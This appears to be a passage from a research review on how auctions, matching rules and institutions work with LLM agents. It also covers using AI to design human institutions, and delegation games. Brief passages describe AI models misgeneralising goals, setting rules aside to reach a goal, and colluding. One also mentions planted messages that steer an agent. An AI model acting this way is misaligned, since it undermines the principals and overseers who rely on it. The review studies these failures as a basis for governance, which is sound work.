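| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The minus signs mean that all four models bid too little on average. The rising price reduced the average error for every model, though only slightly for Gemini. Overbids and underbids partly cancel in these averages. Claude's sealed bids were typically about $2 above or below its value.

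Small underbids cost a bidder little. With a value of $30 and two honest rivals, an agent that bids $5.30 too low gives up about 30 cents of an expected profit of about $3.80, while one that bids $15 too low gives up about $1.80, nearly half. Some of the sealed bids were $10 to $20 off. The rising price removed most of these large errors, which probably matters more than the change in the averages.

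It is less clear which feature of the rising price helped. A rising price avoids case-by-case comparison, but it also replaces an open-ended number with a yes-or-no question. The models didn't seem to need to state the rule, which is to stay while the price is below their value. Claude left within 27 cents of its value on average when it wrote the rule down, and within 43 cents when it didn't.

### Explaining why honesty is safe

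A company whose agent bids in somebody else's auction can't change the format, but it can change the agent's instructions. When Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation that the bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, the average size of the error in sealed bids fell from $3.20 to $1.95. A longer explanation that also described what happens after winning and after losing cut it to $1.29. Each result is statistically significant on its own, but both narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for the 20 prompts in the study.

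They also tested deferred acceptance, a rule that many cities use to assign students to schools. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until there are no more rejections. Students lose nothing by trying for a popular school first, because their second choice will drop a lower-priority student to make room for them. An older rule, the Boston mechanism, fills places permanently in each round, so a student whose first choice rejects them may find their second choice full. Honest ranking is therefore always best under deferred acceptance but not under the Boston mechanism.

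In a test with four students and four schools, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four rankings. A short explanation that a rejection only sends a student on to the next school cut this to 0.2%, or about one pair in every 80 rankings.

By contrast, errors rose when prompts encouraged more strategic thinking. The error rate reached 7.8% with a question about which school the student would apply to after a rejection, and 9.1% with a question about what other students expected the agent to do. Neither question matters under a strategy-proof rule, but including it may lead the model to treat it as relevant.

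Zhu and colleagues also ran deferred acceptance as a series of questions, such as whether a particular school is the student's favourite among those left. This version is obviously strategy-proof for the school priorities they used. The rankings they reconstructed from the answers contained no errors, but this doesn't prove that the models were honest, because a student who gets a place after one answer leaves no ranking to check. When they checked each decision separately, they found 16 errors in 194 decisions by Claude, three in 210 by Gemma and none by the other two models. A designer comparing two formats should use a measure that works for both, such as how often a student ends up at a worse school than they would have by answering honestly.

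Each agent wrote a short plan before bidding, but these plans were a poor guide to the bids. Anyone who used them to choose between the following two prompts would have chosen the wrong one. None of the 600 plans written after the short safety explanation repeated its point, even though the bids improved. When another prompt asked agents to consider the worst case, the share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids didn't clearly improve.

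### Different mistakes, similar remedies

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people in published auction experiments. People who make mistakes in second-price auctions mostly bid too much. In Li's experiment, about half of bids were honest and about 40% were too high. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too much, as people do. Because the seller receives the second-highest bid, human mistakes tend to raise the price, while most of these models' mistakes lower it.

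The plans that Zhu and colleagues collected suggest why. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of the item's value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Even so, a rising price reduced errors for people and for every model with enough data to compare. First-price auctions were harder than second-price auctions for people and for the three larger models that didn't reason at length. So a designer can use human experiments to judge which format is likely to produce fewer mistakes, but they aren't a reliable way to predict prices.

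Four more capable models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, bid an average of only 3 cents away from their values under the standard description of a second-price auction. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bidding to an average error of $8.70. Gemini's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while the two GPT models were unaffected. In 145 plans, most of them written under the new description, Claude correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction and then used it in a second-price one. Testing a single description would not have revealed the effect of the wording, so it is worth testing at least two accurate descriptions.

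### Strategy-proof rules that work less well

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested five matching rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents ranked five possible partners, and all of them knew each other's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier to find. Under deferred acceptance, 95% of the models' rankings were honest, compared with about 55% in a human experiment with the same instructions. When agents chose in a random order, at least 99% of the models' rankings were honest.

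Top trading cycles, in which participants in effect swap their priorities, is also strategy-proof, but Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time. It was usually more honest under a modified version of deferred acceptance where lying can sometimes help. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Gemini's extra lies under top trading cycles couldn't have helped the agents that told them, so they aren't evidence against the theorem. Even when lying provably can't help, an agent may not recognise this, especially if the procedure is complicated.

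The models ranked honestly less often when cast as job seekers than as students or as parents choosing a nursery, although the underlying problem was identical. The drop was clearest for GPT-5.2, under top trading cycles and both versions of deferred acceptance.

Some agents named the rule and its best strategy, though the prompt hadn't mentioned them. They had probably learned about the rule from their training text, an advantage they wouldn't have with a newly invented rule. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of new rules so that later models can learn them. Adding a sentence to the prompt, as Zhu and colleagues did, is quicker.

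### Whether VCG fails when preferences depend on the prompt

All of these tests assume that the incentive guarantee holds, but Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that it fails for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. VCG chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the cost it imposes on the others. In the simplest example, a second-price auction, an agent that values the item at 30 beats a rival that values it at 25, and pays the 25 that the rival loses.

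Guo argues that a language model has no single set of preferences for VCG to use. A compliance assistant might prefer a lenient reading of a regulation when a bank writes its prompt and a strict one when the regulator does. Guo presents a proof that for some combination of prompts, though not necessarily every one, at least one agent can gain by lying.

The natural reply is to define preferences for a given prompt. VCG requires an agent to have definite preferences when it makes its report, but those preferences can differ under other prompts. Guo's own proof keeps the agent's prompt fixed and uses the other prompt only to supply a false report, and the standard VCG theorem already covers every false report.

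For example, suppose two agents must choose a supplier together. The first is prompted to save money, so it values the cheap supplier at 10 and the fast one at zero. The second also values the cheap supplier at 12 and the fast one at zero. Now suppose the first agent pretends it was prompted to hurry, and reports a value of 15 for the fast supplier and zero for the cheap one.

| First agent's report | Supplier chosen | Correct VCG charge | Agent's gain | Gain under Guo's formula |
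|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Cheap | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pretends to be in a hurry | Fast | 12 | −12 | 12 |

The lie leaves the second agent 12 worse off, so VCG charges the first agent 12 for a supplier it doesn't want. The lie is profitable in Guo's proof because the payment formula has the wrong sign, so the first agent receives 12 for harming the second when it should pay 12. In the auction above, the same formula would pay the winner 25. With the correct sign, an agent never gains by lying, whatever the numbers. Its gain under VCG is the total value of the outcome to everyone, minus an amount that its own report can't change, and an honest report already leads VCG to choose the outcome with the highest total.

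The guarantee therefore holds for each prompt. It also extends to the agent's owner, because the owner chooses a report by choosing a prompt. The owner does best with a prompt that makes the agent report the owner's values.

In practice, an agent may still lack the stable preferences required by the earlier checklist. Its prompt might change between its report and the outcome, or it might read a message that an outsider planted to influence it. VCG would then choose the best outcome for values that the owner doesn't hold. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof rules instead, but these also take an agent's preferences as given, so they wouldn't help. A rising-price auction might even make the problem worse, since the agent makes many decisions and its preferences could change before each one. The better argument for obviously strategy-proof rules is that agents make fewer mistakes under them.

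### The right winner from the wrong bids

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two Llama models in a bargaining task and an auction. In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. In the basic version, one agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences. The total value is highest when each agent gets all of its preferred good. Splitting both goods evenly achieves only 75% of that value.

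When the agents talked freely and reached a deal, they achieved 75% to 76% on average, which suggests that many of them settled for something close to an even split, though this comparison is rough because the values varied between trials. A fixed format for offers raised the average to 84% for Llama 4 Scout but only to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures show that the agents missed good trades, but not which agent made a mistake or when, because in bargaining the best offer depends on how the other side will respond.

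The auction, a second-price auction with three bidders, does allow that. The highest value was 90 and the second-highest was 65. Over 30 trials with each model, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most:

| Model | Right winner | Winner bid exactly 90 | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |

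Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that truthfulness depends on both the model and the mechanism. A company that checked only who won would have seen no difference between the two models. Both are fairly small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Albayaydh and Zhao also had to correct an error in their first run that made Llama 4 Scout look less honest than it was. Their program had read the first number in the model's answer as the bid, when the bid was the last number.

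The smaller model's mistakes did no harm only because the next-highest bid was so low. Any bid from 75 to 100 beats a bid of 65 and wins at a price of 65, for a gain of 25. A bid of 75 would have missed a gain of 5 if the rival had bid 85, and a bid of 100 would have lost 5 if the rival had bid 95. A useful test therefore includes rival bids just below and just above the agent's value, where a mistake changes the result.

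## Carrying methods and lessons from AI back to human institutions

Researchers have tried human-designed auctions and matching rules on AI agents. They also use AI to improve the rules that people live under. They can have software search for a better rule, borrow an idea from alignment research, or try out an institution on simulated people. A rule found by software needs a trial with real people. A borrowed idea is useful only if officials learn something from it that economists hadn't already told them, and a simulation is useful only if it predicts what people do.

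### How software learns a rule for sharing

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-tested learned rule in the review by Tacchetti and colleagues. Groups of four people played a version of the public goods game for small sums of real money. In most groups, one player received 10 coins each round and the other three received fewer. Coins put into the pot grew by 60%, and a rule divided the pot among the players.

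Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, while the others have 4 coins each and contribute 4, 2 and 0. The pot grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three familiar rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player (gave 5 of 10) | Gave 4 of 4 | Gave 2 of 4 | Gave 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| By fraction of own coins given | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0 |

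Equal shares reward free riders. Paying players according to how many coins they give removes the reason to free-ride but keeps the rich player ahead. Paying them according to the fraction of their coins they give helps poorer players more, but in this example the rich player put in 5 coins and got back 4.4, and would have done better by giving nothing. If rich players stop contributing, everyone has less to share.

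Koster and colleagues searched for a more popular rule in five steps:

1. They collected data from about 4,000 people who played the game.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate how these people played and voted.
3. They trained another network to adjust the sharing rule, over many simulated games, so as to win more of the imitators' votes.
4. They had new groups of people play ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then vote on which to play again.
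5. They used the new data to improve the imitators, and repeated the process.

The chance of playing again under a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| By coins given | 60.8% |
| By fraction of own coins given | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational simulated players | 57.2% |
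| Human referees | 63.3% |

The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They rewarded poor players too little for giving generously. The learned rule beat them even though, unlike them, it had no memory of earlier rounds.

The rational players in the fourth comparison cared only about their own earnings. The rule the software designed for them paid mostly the three poorer players, who made up the majority. This backfired with real people because the rich player soon stopped contributing. When everyone started with the same number of coins, people liked the two learned rules about equally. A designer therefore needs data on real people most when participants start out unequal.

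The learned rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half, so the 54.5% is the most informative result. Much of the rule's appeal came from a principle philosophers had already proposed, to which the software added a penalty for giving little. Even that advantage disappeared in the most unequal groups, where the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote, too close to half to show a preference either way.

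Other learned mechanisms have had less testing on people. The AI Economist sets taxes in a simulated world where agents gather materials and build houses. It was designed to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, and it set rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% for lower earners, which few governments would consider. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the results of an early trial with human volunteers as "somewhat equivocal".

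Researchers have also used neural networks to design auctions for several items at once, a problem that economists have solved only in special cases. One such network, RegretNet, found the best auction in cases economists had already solved, and raised more revenue than earlier designs in unsolved cases. But the known solutions assume that bidders follow the theory, and people often bid too much.

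### A mediator that holds a simulated election

A vote between two finished rules leaves out discussion, which Tacchetti and colleagues consider a crucial part of democracy. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system to help with discussion. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

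About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a program counts these predictions as votes. The group ranks the leading drafts, criticises the winner, and ranks revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes.

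The Habermas Machine uses alignment technology, but it predicts each person's preferences separately instead of blending everyone's into one score, as an ordinary reward model does. Blending commits the developer to a voting rule that nobody chose. The Habermas Machine combines its predictions using a rule chosen in advance, under which near-identical drafts can't split the vote. Tests with parts of the system removed suggested that this simulated election contributed most to people's support.

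In the main comparison with human mediators, people preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

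Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after mediation but didn't change when people only read each other's opinions. Opinions converged similarly on questions where the human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator collect opinions privately and propose a statement, which a town council could try without AI. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, because it takes seconds to do what takes a person several minutes.

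In a further trial, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

In a later test, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared a version of the Habermas Machine with a simpler method that also picks the best of several drafts. The simpler method did better on a measure calculated by language models, and giving the Habermas Machine more drafts didn't clearly help. But no people rated the statements, and a small general-purpose model wrote them. In the original study, a specially trained reward model had outperformed a much newer general one, so the later test may have left out the part of the method that mattered.

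In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a different system on people in a dispute. It reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs than novice human mediators did. They found only weak evidence that it helped the two sides find deals that were better for both.

The Habermas Machine searches for the statement that people will endorse most, but endorsement is an imperfect measure of good deliberation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that in large groups this could produce short, bland statements. Optimizing an imperfect measure is a familiar problem in alignment research.

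### Four ways for a target to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. For example, an education ministry that wants children to read well might set each school a target for its average score on a reading test.

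The **regressional** problem arises because scores reflect luck as well as ability, so picking the schools with the highest scores also favors lucky ones. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores between schools, a school that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. This happens even when nobody cheats, and no imperfect measure can avoid it.

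An **extremal** failure is possible because the link between scores and reading may hold only over the usual range. Schools that do two hours of test practice a week might produce better readers than schools that do none. A school that does 15 hours is far outside the range the evidence covers, and its pupils may have no time left for books.

In the causal case, the ministry's own action breaks the link between exam scores and reading ability. If it pays for lessons in exam technique, scores rise without any improvement in reading, and they become a worse guide to who reads well.

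In the **adversarial** case, schools act on goals of their own, such as keeping their funding. A school might persuade weak readers to stay home on test day, or a teacher might correct students' answers.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Averaging several years of results reduces the effect of luck but not of absent pupils. An inspector who counts absences won't notice that 15 hours of practice is too much. To check whether exam lessons improve reading, the ministry could give them to some schools and not others, then compare the pupils on a different kind of reading test. An official who knows only that "targets get gamed" might send inspectors to all of these schools, although only the adversarial case involves gaming.

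### When a good target turns harmful

A target can also fail by leaving things out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and a machine whose reward covers only some of them. The paper's example is a website that recommends content, but the model also applies to a school.

Suppose the school's value is the sum of four things: reading, mathematics, the arts and pupils' well-being. Its resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The more the school provides of one thing, the more resources each extra unit of it takes. The school starts with 1 each of reading and mathematics and 7 each of the arts and well-being. The ministry then rewards it for reading and mathematics alone.

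| Reading and mathematics (each) | Arts and well-being (each) | Score on the target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the target works, because the school was neglecting reading and mathematics. True value peaks at 20 and then falls, ending below its starting point, while the score never stops rising. A ministry that evaluated the target early would find real gains and might decide to strengthen it. (Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model against an unaided judge.)

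Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens whichever attributes the target includes, provided it omits at least one and two conditions hold. Pushing far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, and the neglected attributes must be able to fall far enough. The ministry could therefore help by limiting how far they can fall. If it guaranteed at least 3 units each of the arts and well-being, the school would end at 18.8, better than where it began. A minimum number of hours for music is a crude version of such a guarantee.

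Another remedy is to change the target regularly, so that it always covers whatever most needs improving. In the example, the ministry should stop pushing reading and mathematics once all four amounts reach 5. This works only if the ministry can react faster than schools change, and if schools cut the arts only when doing so raises their scores. The ministry also has to know roughly how the arts and well-being are doing, which it may have left out of the target because they were hard to measure. Inspecting a small sample of schools in depth would help, even if inspecting every school that way were too expensive.

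### What economists already knew

Economists already knew much of this. Holmstrom and Milgrom used their multitask model to explain why strongly rewarding measured work can hurt work that isn't measured, and economists had long studied contracts that leave things out. Manheim and Garrabrant link their variants of Goodhart's law to the Lucas critique in economics and to Campbell's law, a similar warning about social indicators.

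Alignment research does add some precision. In the multitask model, an agent settles on the best response to a contract. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell follow how the agent's behavior changes before it reaches that point, which explains why an early evaluation can be misleading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimizing a measure too hard is either useless or harmful, depending on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

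An example shows why large errors matter so much. Suppose one honest school in 1,000 earns a perfect score, but one school in 100 fakes its results and always reports a perfect score. About ten in eleven perfect scores are fake. A prize for perfect scores would go mostly to cheats, even though 99% of schools are honest and the average score is still a fair guide. The ministry would do better to reward schools for passing a moderate threshold and to audit the best results first.

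These refinements are useful, but they come from theory. To show that alignment research has helped human institutions, a public body would have to use one of these ideas to redesign a target and get better results than it would have by following economists' existing advice. A ministry could run that comparison across school districts.

### Markets with simulated traders

Trying a new rule on a school district takes years, so it is tempting to try it on language models first. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, did this with markets. Four simulated buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four simulated sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept the models, values, costs and goals the same and changed only the trading rules:

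- **Call market.** Everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- **Posted offers.** Sellers name prices, and each buyer picks one or passes.
- **Posted bids.** Buyers name prices, and each seller picks one or passes.
- **Double auction.** Traders arrive in random order and can accept an existing offer or make a new one.
- **Bargaining.** The software pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the bid is at least the asking price.

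The table gives the share of the possible gain that traders achieved. The average covers four models, including GPT-5 mini.

| Rule | Average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Double auction | 71.5% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
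| Bargaining | 56.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The trading rules changed who benefited. Buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14% when buyers posted them. A report on how a group of AI agents behaved should therefore state the rules they worked under as well as the model used.

The results are much weaker evidence about people. Someone choosing between bargaining and a double auction would pick bargaining if they simulated the market with Gemini, but the double auction if they simulated it with Claude. The simulation doesn't show which model is more like a human trader, and averaging the models doesn't solve this. Chupilkin warns against reading the figures as facts about human markets, partly because the models had no money at stake and no trading experience. In the public goods game, punishment sharply raised people's contributions but slightly lowered those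 of the models Teo tested, so even the direction of a simulated effect can be wrong.

Part of the result carries over to people, because random pairing wastes some opportunities whoever the traders are. Even if every trader named their true value or cost, bargaining would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average, because the software would sometimes pair a keen buyer with an expensive seller. The further drop from 84% to the models' 56% depends on how the models behaved. A researcher can separate the two parts by also running the market with simple programs that always name their true value or cost.

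Researchers need to test a simulation before relying on it to predict behaviour. They can first check whether it reproduces the effects of past rule changes, preferably ones too recent or obscure to be in the model's training data. They can then write down a prediction for a new rule before trying the rule on a small group of people. Koster and colleagues trained their simulated players on human data and then had real people vote on the rule, so a poor imitation would have shown up as lost votes in the experiment, before any government relied on it.

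### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that a rule can be popular in an experiment and still lack legitimacy. Citizens expect to understand the rules that bind them and to be able to change them, but neural networks are hard to interpret. Koster and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving their network no memory, so they could draw its entire rule as a simple chart. People can debate such a rule and write it into law without using the network again. Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to stay in charge of policy.

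This reply works less well for the Habermas Machine, which writes something new each time. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus misreads Habermas, who never said that deliberation should be organised around it. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record a disagreement, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

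According to *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people who see little benefit in AI are less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, while those who see a lot of benefit are more willing. An AI-run citizens' assembly could therefore attract an unrepresentative group, even if it treated participants fairly. Organisers could also offer groups with a human mediator, and check whether these reach different conclusions from the AI-mediated groups.

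Another worry is that a rule that maximises votes can ignore whoever is outnumbered. In the sharing game the outnumbered player was the rich one, so the experiment provides little evidence about poor or unpopular minorities. Koster and colleagues suggest building protections into the quantity the software maximises, as constitutions do for governments. The Habermas Machine did not underweight minorities, who made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after criticism.

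Another fair criticism is that the tasks are tiny. Four strangers share coins for ten rounds, with no jobs, families or lawyers involved, and the Habermas Machine has worked only with groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time until one remains. Residents could check each stage, but nobody knows whether a minority view at many tables would survive three rounds of merging. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that the field is at the proof-of-concept stage and that its designs aren't ready for real use.

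The hardest objection to answer is that people change their behaviour once a rule is in force. Simulated players learn from people who lived under the old rule, so they may not predict how people will behave under the new one. One response is to retrain the simulated players repeatedly as the rule changes. HCMD-zero starts with a random sharing rule, collects human play and votes, trains new simulated players on them, improves the rule, tries it on new people and repeats the process. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Another response is to let simulated players adapt fully to each version of the rule before the software changes it again.

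Neither method deals with people who try to exploit the rules. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that a determined player might disrupt a learned rule, and that people who know their choices will train it might play differently to influence the result. Ten rounds is also far too short for players to get expert help in exploiting a rule, as taxpayers do from accountants.

AI agents can help find loopholes in rules even if they are nothing like people. The simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to reduce their tax by moving income from one year to another, which real taxpayers also do. Predicting how many people will use a loophole requires a good model of people, but finding it only requires an agent that tries hard enough. Before a new tax or target takes effect, a government could use a few thousand agents to look for ways around it, have officials check whether each workaround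 would work in practice, and fix the rule while nobody yet depends on it.

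## Deciding whether to improve the model or the institution around it

A government that closes a tax loophole improves the rules, while a developer that retrains a model improves one of the participants. Anyone with a limited budget has to choose between these approaches or divide the money. The choice depends partly on whether progress on human coordination or AI alignment also counts as progress on the other, which is the third meaning of transfer. If institutions that work for people also work for AI agents, lawyers and economists are already doing part of the alignment work. If they don't, AI agents need their own institutions, or developers need to build models that require less governing.

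### Christiano and Critch

In 2021 Paul Christiano debated this with Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. Critch had described a future where competing companies hand more and more of their work to AI, until even their shareholders no longer receive profits. Christiano thought that good single-single alignment would basically prevent this. In Critch's story, people adopt less reliable systems because those systems are more capable, so research that makes reliable systems more attractive would change what they choose.

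Suppose a well-aligned system earns a company 80. A badly aligned one earns 100 but carries a risk that the company counts as a loss of 10, so the company prefers it by 90 to 80. If alignment research raises the earnings of the well-aligned system to 95, the company switches to that system.

Critch's reply concerned the figure of 10. He expected companies to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to serve their own stakeholders, which might be far short of what humanity needs. Suppose the risk's total cost to everyone is 50. A law that charged the company the full 50 would make the badly aligned system worth only 50 to it, and the company would switch without any new research. In this example, either better alignment or better rules would lead the company to the same decision.

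They agreed on more than this suggests. Both thought that people would handle dangers better if they could more often reach deals that benefit everyone, and that AI could make such deals easier or harder. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment.

Christiano and Critch disagreed about what researchers should work on. Christiano expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be much like coordination among people. He therefore thought that improving existing institutions, or studying their problems in detail, was generally worth more than technical work on groups of AI systems. Critch thought coordination among AI systems was a different kind of problem. He also thought Christiano undervalued technical work that could help people, and gave the example of smart contracts, programs that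 carry out an agreement automatically and that both sides can inspect beforehand.

Experiments since then give some support to both Critch and Christiano. People rely on reputation constantly, but it did little to help the models cooperate in CoopEval, which favours Critch. However, those models had instructions to maximise their own points, whereas Christiano was talking about reasonably aligned systems. A fairer test would give each agent a principal with their own interests and check whether the agents make and keep the deals their principals would.

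### Two loyal agents and a shared server

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), separate the two kinds of failure mathematically. In a delegation game, each person hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what its principal wants. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents don't work well together. Each can come from what the agents want (alignment) or from what they are able to do (capability). Their example is two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a coast road:

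| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The car wants speed but its passenger wants the sea view | The car misjudges which route is better |
| Cooperation | Each car wants the motorway to itself | The cars can't communicate well enough to avoid a jam |

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control can still leave the principals with almost nothing, even in a game with only one equilibrium. For example, suppose two companies' agents run jobs on a shared server. An agent can wait its turn or keep resubmitting its jobs, which pushes the other agent's jobs out of the queue. The table gives the number of jobs finished each day, with company A's first.

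| | B's agent waits | B's agent resubmits |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent waits | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| A's agent resubmits | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Resubmitting always gets an agent's own company one more job, so this is the same kind of dilemma as Bill and Rose's caps. Two perfectly loyal agents both resubmit, and each company finishes one job instead of 99. Making the agents less loyal might help, but nobody would want to buy them.

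To measure how well agents cooperate, Sourbut and colleagues use the share *c* of the avoidable loss that the agents manage to avoid. If the agents are loyal, make no mistakes and give each principal's interests the right weight, then

shortfall ≤ (1 − *c*) × (best average result − worst equilibrium result)

The best average here is 99 jobs per company and the equilibrium gives 1, so agents with a *c* of one-half lose at most half the difference, or 49 jobs per company. The measure doesn't depend on whether they avoid the loss through promises, conversation, norms or institutions, so a limit on resubmissions would do as well as a friendly agreement.

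The full result adds terms for disloyalty, individual mistakes and unequal treatment. In some games, a tiny mistake by each agent turns the best possible outcome into nearly the worst. Even loyal and cooperative agents may favour one principal by giving that principal's wishes more weight than the principals themselves would.

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, and varied one of the four measures at a time while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals did better as any of the measures improved, and alignment mattered more than capability. The researchers attribute this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games, so the result is little evidence about a market with thousands of agents.

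Their attempt to estimate the measures from data shows that you can't tell how well agents would do alone just by watching them work together, or vice versa. A company needs to test its agents both alone and together to find out which failure it has.

None of this refutes Christiano, who didn't claim that loyal agents would never get into a dilemma. The two companies could call each other and agree on a limit, as people do now. The problem is harder when the agents' owners don't know each other, or when the damage is done before anyone calls.

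### The case for institutions first

Several researchers argued in 2026 that such cases will become common. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues describe computing power, public databases and open-source code as "artificial commons", which agents can exhaust much as boats exhaust a fishery. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* extends the point to larger scales, arguing that aligned agents can form a harmful group, and that an aligned group can still do harm once it interacts with other groups, markets and governments.

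The most ambitious proposal comes from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in a companion paper to their Cournot experiment. They give three reasons not to rely on training:

- A model may learn a different goal from the intended one. In one experiment, a game-playing system trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to run right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.
- A model may set its rules aside when they stand in the way of a goal.
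- Agents that behave well alone may end up colluding.

They propose to put the constraints outside the model in a "governance graph", a public chart of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The chart specifies what evidence moves an agent from one standing to another and how the agent can recover. One program checks for violations, another imposes the penalties, and a log records everything. Agents could keep any goals, including a preference for deception, because breaking the rules would no longer benefit them.

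The proof requires the sanction to exceed the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules. On the shared server, resubmitting gains one job, so a guaranteed penalty worth two jobs is enough. This is Becker's rule with a detection rate of 100%. If the program misses some violations, the penalty must be larger.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to check than agents. With 1,000 agents, a tester would have to examine each one and all 499,500 pairs, whereas a designer checks the chart once, however many agents join. But part of that check is whether the penalties exceed the gains from breaking the rules, and those gains depend on what the agents can do, both alone and together. The proof covers only an agent that breaks the rules alone. A penalty of 5 deters an agent that would gain 3 alone, but not ten agents that would each gain 8 by acting together.

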